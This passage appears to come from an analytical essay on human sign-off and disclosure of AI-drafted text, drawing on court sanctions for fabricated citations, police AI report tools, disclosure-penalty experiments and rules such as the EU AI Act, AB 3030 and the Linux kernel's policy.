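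Castel held that a careless inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, and wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March. Even the lawyers defending them initially listed three of the fake cases in their own brief, though they quickly noticed and corrected the error.

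The same division of labour caused problems in two 2025 cases. In Lacey v. State Farm, in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put its citations in a brief without knowing that AI had produced them. In Johnson v. Dunn, in Alabama, a partner added ChatGPT's citations to motions that a colleague had drafted.

| Case | Who used AI | Who else put their name to it or filed it | Who checked the citations first | Result |
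|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata, 2023 | Schwartz | LoDuca, who signed | Nobody | $5,000 fine |
| Lacey, 2025 | Lawyer at the first firm | Lawyers at the second firm | Nobody | Firms paid about $31,000 |
| Johnson, 2025 | Partner who added citations | Two colleagues named on the motions | Nobody | Reprimands and removal from the case |

The courts treated the signers differently. In Lacey, the retired judge who handled the dispute penalised the firms but no individual lawyers. He criticised one lawyer for putting colleagues at risk by passing on AI research without saying where it came from. In Johnson, the judge reprimanded all three lawyers, including a senior partner who had left the checking to others. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether such harsh penalties are justified, because fake citations usually have little effect on the outcome of a case and some are honest mistakes.

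In November 2026, a Delaware judge was more lenient with a lawyer in LoDuca's position. Three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules with a brief that contained AI-generated authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

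These lawyers could each assume that somebody else had done the checking, like the teams that processed foreclosure affidavits. But even when a second reader finds errors, the signer may not check that they have been fixed. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk caught made-up quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version unread. It still had seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

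### Two judges withdraw their orders

Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, who also sign text their staff draft. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion with invented quotations. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order that named the wrong parties and misquoted a state law.

That October, both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in letters that AI was involved. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft. Both judges said the text had gone onto the public record before their usual review, which lawyers reading the orders had no way to know.

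Wingate then arranged for a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached. The printouts are a sensible addition because no one can print a nonexistent case without fabricating its text, but they don't guarantee that anyone reads the cases.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps the best-known database of AI errors in court. It had 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He defines its scope in *AI Hallucination Cases* as decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, plus a few where AI use remained unproven.

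This means it doesn't count sanctions, and most entries aren't about lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 involved a professional sanction and 158 involved a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mostly credits better AI models and tools. That's plausible, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that made-up citations didn't consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, though newer models may do better.

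Slow reporting could also explain much of the fall. At the end of 2025, the database had 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,203, of which *Commit or Abstain?* dates 1,264 to 2026. That leaves

2,203 − 1,264 = 939

from earlier years, so the total for those years had grown by 32% after they ended. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 23% more cases to match the first. The first quarter's total may still grow too, so the fall could be real, but it's too early to be sure.

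### What the count can't show

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so we can't calculate how often those filings contain errors. Vaquill counted 207 US cases involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. If lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted papers in 2025 and 400,000 in 2026, the rate of detected errors would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.9 per thousand. If they filed only 120,000 in 2026, it would have risen to 3.0.

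To estimate AI use among people without lawyers, researchers ran a sample of their complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through a program that detects AI text. It flagged 18% of those from 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. *The New Pro Se* (2026) gives a figure of about 14% for self-represented complaints that didn't use a standard form. Neither estimate covers lawyers, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such detectors a suspect research method.

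The flagged complaints in *The New Pro Se* also contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. Their signers therefore have more citations to check, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers usually can't use commercial legal databases to check them.

The database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so it isn't a random sample. If a cited case is fictional, the error is easy to expose because a search finds nothing, but a real case that doesn't quite support the argument takes much longer to catch. Judges who have read about AI errors probably look harder for them, which would raise the count even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

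The biggest problem with using these cases to judge the effect of signing is the lack of a comparison group. Courts strike unsigned papers, so practically every filing in the database was signed. The cases show that some lawyers sign briefs without checking them, but we can't use them to estimate how many more errors lawyers would leave in if they didn't have to sign.

### Do sanctions or certificates help?

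Nobody seems to have measured whether sanctions make lawyers check AI text more carefully. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, despite the publicity around Mata. But AI use was growing quickly, and the number might have risen further without sanctions.

Judges have limited confidence in sanctions as a deterrent. The judge in Johnson wrote that fines and public embarrassment evidently weren't enough. Scepticism about Rule 11 also predates AI. The Federal Judicial Center's *Final Report on Rule 11 to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* describes a survey from the early 1990s, when the rule still made sanctions compulsory. Only about one federal judge in ten rated the rule very effective, and slightly more found it ineffective.

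The typical fine is small compared with the cost of checking. Suppose it takes a lawyer two hours to look up every citation in a brief, and she could have billed that time at $300 an hour. A $3,000 fine on its own makes the check worthwhile only if skipping it carries a risk of more than

600/3,000 = 20%

of being fined. Of course, most lawyers have more to lose than the fine. Clients may leave, the bar may investigate, and the story may be in the news the next day.

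Courts have also tied penalties to what lawyers do after someone finds the error. Vaquill quotes two federal appeals courts from 2026. One said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been more open, and the other said it might have been. In an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the legal claims those cases had been cited to support. The judge called this a coverup, and the payments totaled $110,204. Rewarding honesty makes sense, but it gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit errors than to look for them.

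Some judges now require filers to submit a certificate about AI. In May 2025, José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, began requiring people to identify the AI-generated parts of a filing, name the tools they used and certify that they had checked every citation, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas and California have proposed similar rules.

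A certificate like this largely repeats what Rule 11 already requires, so there is good reason to doubt that it will change much. But "I checked every citation" is more specific than a promise of reasonable inquiry, and harder to sign in good conscience if you haven't checked any. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current patchwork of orders has done little to stop fake citations. Some lawyers will also certify things that aren't true. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the filings in Couvrette included a false certificate of the word count, even though word processors count words automatically.

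Researchers could study courts before and after they began requiring a certificate and use similar courts without the requirement as a control, as Cunningham and colleagues did for audit partners. Charlotin's database would be a poor measure for this, because a judge who requires certificates may also be more likely to look for fake citations. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings from both kinds of court would be better, and would also provide the missing error rate.

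### From body-camera audio to police report

No opposing lawyer reviews the first version of a police report. The officer's account may influence prosecutors' decision to charge someone long before anyone challenges it in court.

Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes the first draft of a police report. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated the product, says Draft One doesn't use the video. If a driver's hands were shaking and nobody mentioned it aloud, the draft can't include that detail unless the officer adds it.

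The draft contains bracketed placeholders where the officer should fill in details. After editing, he signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that he reviewed it for accuracy. He then copies the text into the official report. In the version EFF investigated, the draft disappeared when he closed the window, according to StateScoop.

When the product came out, Police Magazine reported Axon's claim that the placeholders ensure proofreading, because officers have to fill in or remove each one. The company also limited the tool to minor incidents and charges by default. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, doubts that officers will review drafts as carefully as they should.

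A placeholder makes the officer look at one spot. But the officer can just delete it, and it marks only the places where the software predicts something is missing. If the transcript turns "I didn't hit him" into "I did hit him", no bracket marks the mistake. Departments can reportedly also have the software insert an obviously absurd sentence to see whether officers remove it. This is a simple version of the reliance drills suggested for doctors, but an officer who only skims the report could still pass.

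Axon points out that officers already sign reports they didn't write, for example after dictating them over the phone. The two cases are only partly comparable, because Draft One, like a medical scribe, also chooses what goes into the first draft.

### The missing drafts

EFF's main criticism is that nobody can audit the tool properly. Its announcement of its investigation says that if a signed report contains a false statement, there is no record of whether the officer or the AI introduced it. The recording may prove that the statement is false, but not who wrote it. An officer could therefore blame the software for his own lie, or take the blame for the software's mistake.

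Axon told Ars Technica that officers remain fully responsible for the content, and that a human must edit, review and approve every report. It said Draft One mirrors the usual process, in which police keep only the final report.

Officers did throw away their own rough drafts in the past, but they had written everything in the final report themselves. An AI draft is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed, and throwing it away makes the officer's signature look like proof of authorship. An officer who signs without reading then also has little reason to fear that somebody will compare the draft with the final report.

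According to EFF, the King County prosecutor's office, which covers Seattle, told police in a memo that it wouldn't accept narratives produced with AI assistance, though it hoped to rely on them in future. The memo mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who hadn't been at the scene. That officer's colleague should have spotted the error immediately if he had read the report.

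### California requires police to keep the first draft

California's SB 524 addresses the missing drafts and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*. The California Legislature's *SB 524* analysis records that State Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, complained that police agencies were largely keeping their trials of Draft One secret.

*California SB 524*, available in full from AGORA, requires agencies to have a policy that every AI-assisted report name the program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the draft was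 based on.

The signature adds little to what officers were already asked to do in Draft One. Keeping the draft is the bigger change, because a defence lawyer who obtains it can ask the officer why he left a particular sentence in. But under the law an AI draft isn't the officer's own statement, so the lawyer can't simply treat its mistakes as things the officer said.

Very little is known about how much officers edit AI drafts. Axon offers agencies reports on how many drafts each user generates and how many they submit or copy, but these counts don't show whether the user read the drafts. Axon also describes a feature that identifies an agency's preferred style by comparing drafts with finished reports. It extracts recurring patterns rather than content, but a similar comparison could show which officers change nothing.

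Even that wouldn't show how many errors they miss. To find out, researchers would need to compare the AI draft and the signed report with the video, which is an unusually good record of what happened. California agencies now have to keep these drafts. But the state exempts police narratives from public disclosure, according to EFF, so outside researchers would probably need an agency's cooperation.

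## What recipients are told, and rules that let human review replace disclosure

California now requires police officers to say when AI helped write a report. A budget manager has no such duty when she sends the finance director a memo, and many people in her position don't mention that they used AI.

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that weren't transparent, such as presenting its text as their own or avoiding mention of it. The study also found that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, including some who said they rarely did so. At least 23% must therefore have done both, though perhaps not on the same piece of work. The employees were among more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study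 reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

Newer figures for hiding AI use are lower, at least in the US. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 working adults for the software vendor WalkMe, in which the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. In a survey of 1,006 US office workers by Atlassian, another vendor, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers. But BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a third vendor's finding that 45% of employees keep quiet about their AI use.

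These surveys asked different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. The budget manager might tell everyone at lunch that she uses AI and still send a memo without saying AI drafted it. People showing the AI ghostwriter effect similarly left the AI out of the author field without necessarily trying to deceive anyone. According to BetaNews, employees over 28 mostly said they didn't feel the need to disclose, while younger ones worried that colleagues would judge them or think they were cutting corners.

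### What it costs to admit using AI

The younger employees have a point. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*, with more than 5,000 participants in total, on how people react when someone discloses using AI. Disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples: students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

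The researchers also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. So if the budget manager writes "drafted with AI, checked by me", mentioning her check probably won't prevent the loss of trust.

Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so whether hiding it preserves more trust than disclosing it depends on the chance of getting caught. If disclosure would lower the director's trust in the manager by 16 points and exposure would lower it by 32, hiding the AI use loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance is probably lower than that for an ordinary memo.

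*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster by the same team, describes a hiring task in which participants had an incentive to choose well. Those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

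Atlassian tested the same thing by showing 961 workers an identical email summarising a business proposal, with or without a note that the sender had used AI. Participants who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the sender for a high-visibility project. The gap shrank by eight points when the note said that AI had helped "the team and client" rather than saved the sender time.

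| Who judged | What they judged | Effect of disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Professor using AI for grading | 16% less trust |
| Clients | Graphic designers | 20% less trust |
| Office workers | Sender of an email | 24 points less likely to recommend |
| Engineers at a Chinese technology company | Author of identical code | Competence rated 9% lower |
| Readers, in 16 experiments | Creative writing | Ratings 6.2% lower |
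| Microsoft engineers | Author of identical code | No detectable effect |

The fourth row comes from *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), and the fifth comes from *The authenticity penalty*, which pools results from 27,491 people. The rows measure different things, so a 20% fall in one isn't necessarily worse than a 9% fall in another.

In the study in the last row, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the engineers were told that each piece's author had used AI or had not. Competence ratings differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, well within chance, compared with 0.31 at the Chinese company. The engineers did rate identical code lower when its supposed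 author was junior.

Butler and colleagues think the AI penalty disappeared because almost everyone at Microsoft uses AI (97.8% of participants used it to write code). The Chinese result fits this explanation, since the penalty there came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Atlassian also found that the stigma of laziness nearly vanished in companies that celebrate AI use. Schilke and Reimann's results fit less well, because in their experiments trust fell even among people who often used AI. The penalty may depend more on whether colleagues regard AI use as normal than on how much any one of them uses it.

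Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label. They mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code labelled as AI-assisted, and in 7 of 236 on the other code. This difference shows that some noticed the label, but the researchers didn't check how many.

### Patients and readers

Patients seem to react much as clients do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at made-up adverts for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. But a promise never to use AI may itself attract some patients. Doctors who say nothing about AI, as most do, might be rated somewhere in between, so the study may overstate what they would lose by disclosing that they use it.

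How much disclosure hurts an author's reputation also depends on the kind of text. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to rate the author of a text, then told them what percentage of it came from AI and asked again. (AI had written all of it.) Ratings of the author's trustworthiness and competence generally fell, and they fell most for social and personal writing, such as thank-you letters and a note to a friend in hospital. The drop was smaller among readers who knew more about AI.

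Readers also think disclosure is more necessary than writers do. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) found this in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, which asked 727 people to consider imaginary situations, some as readers and some as writers. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers felt a greater need for disclosure but writers felt a smaller one. If that carries over to real offices, the people who direct the AI least will also be the least inclined to mention it.

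### Does knowing make recipients check?

Recipients can trust a writer less without checking the text more. When the finance director learns that AI drafted the memo, he might look up the travel figure, or he might just think less of his manager and read no further.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. Every system gave a paper a lower rating when the paper said that AI had done all the work, but none checked the code or the data. There was no sign of a penalty when the paper said that AI had only assisted.

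In a survey of 2,078 US workers cited by Shadow AI Watch (2026), 77% said they review a colleague's work more carefully when they know it involved AI. These answers are self-reported, like those Kelley and colleagues collected.

In the Microsoft experiment, engineers left about as many comments on code labelled as AI-assisted as on the rest. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers analysed the number of comments rather than the number of bugs found, so engineers may have read the labelled code more carefully without commenting more. Some engineers made little effort, leaving no comments even on code with bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

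*Label Over Logic?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a name makes readers less critical. Participants rated how logical comments were, and some of the comments contained fallacies. Each participant saw the comments under one label or none. The table shows the average rating of the fallacious comments among the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label.

| Label on the comment | Average rating of fallacies |
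|---|---|
| None | 2.35 |
| AI | 2.48 |
| AI+Human | 2.59 |
| Human+AI | 3.35 |
| Human | 3.35 |

The human label made bad arguments look better, while the AI label made people no more critical than no label did. An office email always carries a human label, because the sender's name is at the top. On this evidence, the director is already reading the manager's memo too generously. A line saying that AI helped her might not change that, but one saying that AI wrote it and she helped might. However, spotting a fallacy is different from spotting a wrong travel figure, which doesn't look illogical.

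### Readers who could look up the source

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, measured checking more directly. Forty people read short news articles that ChatGPT had written or edited. After each article, they could spend a token to see which news organisation's story it was based on.

| Disclosure at the top of the article | Source checks per article |
|---|---|
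| None | 0.31 |
| One line | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 0.46 |

This apparent benefit of disclosure may instead come from the study's design. Everyone read the articles without disclosure first, and the researchers had told participants that tokens were limited, although they weren't. A sensible reader would therefore save tokens at the start and spend them freely towards the end, which would produce the same pattern even if disclosure had no effect. Eight participants said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Only four mentioned AI as a reason, and far more mentioned interest in the topic.

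Six of the 40 participants said they hadn't noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, despite instructions to read it, and the researchers excluded them. In ordinary life, some readers would also miss the disclosure, so its real effect is probably smaller than the effect among the remaining 34.

### Polished drafts

The largest experiment on recipients' checking comes from Atlassian, which sells office collaboration software and has an interest in how people share drafts. Atlassian asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two serious flaws. It recommended a self-help website with no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the drop in requests.

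One group read rough notes, a second read a version that AI had polished, and a third read the polished version marked "Early Draft", with a request for feedback. Readers of the unmarked polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw than readers of the rough notes, and 15% less likely to flag the second, even though they spent 62% more time reading. Adding the "Early Draft" label and the request for feedback almost eliminated this gap.

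All three groups read proposals with the same substance, but the polished version seems to have been longer as well as smoother. Atlassian says people took 62% more time and read 31% more slowly, which is possible only if they had between 12% and 24% more words to read. Some readers may have missed the flaws because there was more text around them. An AI model also judged whether participants had spotted the flaws.

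None of the three groups read a label about AI, so the experiment didn't test the effect of disclosing AI use. But it suggests that a few words at the top of a document can change how people read it. "Early Draft" may work better than "drafted with AI" because it tells readers that the text isn't finished and that the sender wants criticism, but a manager can't honestly put it on a final memo.

### When a weaker first check leaves fewer errors

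Suppose a department sends 100 AI drafts, of which 20 contain an error. If the signers disclose that AI wrote them, they catch 45% of the errors, and recipients catch 30% of the rest. If the signers send the drafts as their own, they feel more exposed and catch 55%, but recipients check less carefully and catch only 10% of the rest.

| | AI disclosed | Signed as own |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 20 |
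| Caught by the signer | 9 | 11 |
| Caught by the recipient | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Errors that survive | 7.7 | 8.1 |

Signing the drafts as their own makes the signers better checkers, and slightly more errors still get through. To break even, signers who don't disclose would have to catch a share *s* such that

20 × (1 − *s*) × 0.90 = 7.7, which gives *s* ≈ 57%.

These percentages are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Disclosure leaves fewer errors than signing only if recipients catch at least 26% of the remaining errors. If disclosure raised their catch rate by only about a third, as the one-line label raised source-checking in Prajod and colleagues' study, the rate would go from 10% to about 13%. Then 9.5 errors would remain, and signing the drafts as one's own would be clearly better.

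The example's assumption about signers is just as uncertain. Nobody has shown that people catch ten percentage points more errors when they claim a draft as their own, and Wiles and colleagues' experiment with managers showed no sign of such an effect. If signers catch 55% of errors either way, 6.3 errors remain with disclosure and 8.1 without it, and even a small increase in recipients' checking reduces the total.

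It also matters whether recipients can check the message. The finance director can open the accounts, but a patient can't tell that a doctor's advice on vaccines is out of date. A notice about AI won't help her catch that error, although she may see that the reply ignores something she wrote. Where recipients can't check much, catching errors depends almost entirely on the signer.

### Rules that accept review instead of disclosure

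Two well-known laws rely on the signer in this way. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties have applied since August 2026, covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article under its own name without a label if an editor has reviewed it. The rule doesn't apply to an internal budget memo.

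California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. These facilities must tell patients that AI generated the message and how to reach a human. The requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law also exempts appointment reminders and bills.

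There is a decent case for both laws. A doctor who has carefully corrected a draft has done what the patient needs, and the experiments above suggest that an honest label would still reduce the patient's trust in her. News publishers face a similar problem. Prajod and colleagues' detailed labels stated that a human had reviewed the article, yet only 4 of 18 people wanted to subscribe after reading mostly AI-generated articles with that label, compared with half of all participants when there was no label. The groups are tiny, but a fall of that size would matter to a publisher.

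The exemption also gives organisations a reason to pay for review, because a reviewed text doesn't need the label. One proper check by an editor takes less time than a thousand readers each looking up the source. If every text that involved AI carried a notice, people would soon stop reading the notices. Several of Prajod and colleagues' participants predicted this when they compared long disclosures to cookie banners.

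The exemption doesn't depend on how well someone reviews the draft. A clinician who skims a draft and sends it has arguably read and reviewed it, and the patient gets no warning. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, each error in the drafts was missed by most of the physicians who reviewed them. AB 3030 doesn't require the clinic to record who reviewed the draft, how long the review took or what changed.

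The AI Act doesn't define an adequate review either. Under the first draft of a voluntary EU code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, publishers who rely on the exemption would document who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved. These records would help a regulator find a publisher with no review process, but they wouldn't show whether the editor caught anything, and readers wouldn't see them.

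Both laws therefore let a human check replace the warning to the recipient, who can't observe that check. This assumes that the signer's catch rate, as defined in the worked example, is high enough to make up for the recipient checking less carefully.

### Rules that require both

Scientific journals mostly expect disclosure even when a human takes responsibility for the text. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel discussion among journal editors that August. Under the policies they described, human authors are generally held responsible and are still expected to disclose substantial AI help.

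Disclosure rules vary a lot. JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, asks authors to name the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the affected content. Authors must also verify all of the AI's output and accept full responsibility for it. The publisher Wiley asks for disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but not for basic spelling and grammar. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI policy at the time of the panel and relied on its general rules.

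SB 524, the California police law, combines disclosure with a signed verification in the same way. So do the rules for contributing to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers. Each contribution must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. According to the project's documentation, AI tools must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify a contribution. The human who submits AI-generated code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. The contribution should also carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

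In legal terms, a contributor who signs off certifies only that she wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence, not that the code works. The duty to review it comes from the documentation rather than the sign-off.

The argument for requiring both human review and disclosure is strongest where recipients are experts who can use the information. A journal referee who knows that AI drafted the literature review can look up the references, and a kernel maintainer can run extra tests. Minge Xie, one of the editors on the panel, rejected a manuscript after he found a fabricated reference. Disclosure also lets a project search for the contributions that name a particular model if that model turns out to make a particular mistake.

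The argument against requiring disclosure is that people can easily ignore the rule, which puts honest people who follow it at a disadvantage. Xie thinks journals can neither prevent undisclosed AI use nor reliably police it, and should judge the work on its merits. Several other editors agreed that bans would be difficult to enforce, and the panel suggested no dependable way to catch authors who don't disclose. Enforcement is possible in special cases, but it requires trickery. Ye describes how ICML, a large machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to identify reviewers who seemed to have broken a ban on AI, and then rejected hundreds of submissions.

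Even honest authors can struggle to comply with disclosure rules. An audience member told the panel that they had consulted many models in about a hundred interactions and could no longer reconstruct which had contributed what. One editor advised saying so. Readers learn little from a bare statement that the author used AI, because it doesn't show whether the AI corrected a comma or invented a proof.

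Ye argues that organisations should decide which judgements a person must be able to explain and defend, describe what the AI did, and protect people who are open about using it from automatically losing credit. Ye considers "Was AI used?" the wrong question to start with. In the Chinese newsrooms that Ye discusses, journalists used AI widely but hid it from colleagues, who might have thought them lazy. Requiring disclosure in such a newsroom may mainly lead people to hide their AI use better.

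Publishers can also disclose AI use and have a human review the text when no law requires either. Lichtenberg's article ends with a note that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor verified the accuracy of the information before publication. Readers learn from the note what the AI was used for and what the editor claims to have checked, which they wouldn't learn from an "AI-assisted" label or a byline alone.

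### What each rule accepts as proof

| Rule | Must recipients learn about the AI? | Evidence that a person checked |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Not if someone reviewed the text and holds editorial responsibility | No specific record in the Act |
| California's AB 3030 | Not if a licensed provider read and reviewed it | No specific record |
| JAMA | Yes, in detail | Authors must verify all AI output and accept responsibility |
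| Linux kernel | Yes, with the tool and model named | A sign-off, plus a duty to review |

None of these rules requires the signer to show what she checked, so a false statement to JAMA or a false sign-off is as easy to write as a true one.

The kernel's documentation allows maintainers to treat AI-assisted code like any other, reject it outright or demand extra testing. They may also ask the contributor to explain the code in enough detail to show that she understands it. This is close to the accountability that worked best in the laboratory, because she knows in advance that a knowledgeable person may ask how her contribution works. Maintainers can use the "Assisted-by" line to see which contributions involved AI and decide when to ask. A patient in California can also write back to her doctor, but she has no reason to ask whether he read the AI draft if nobody has told her there was one.
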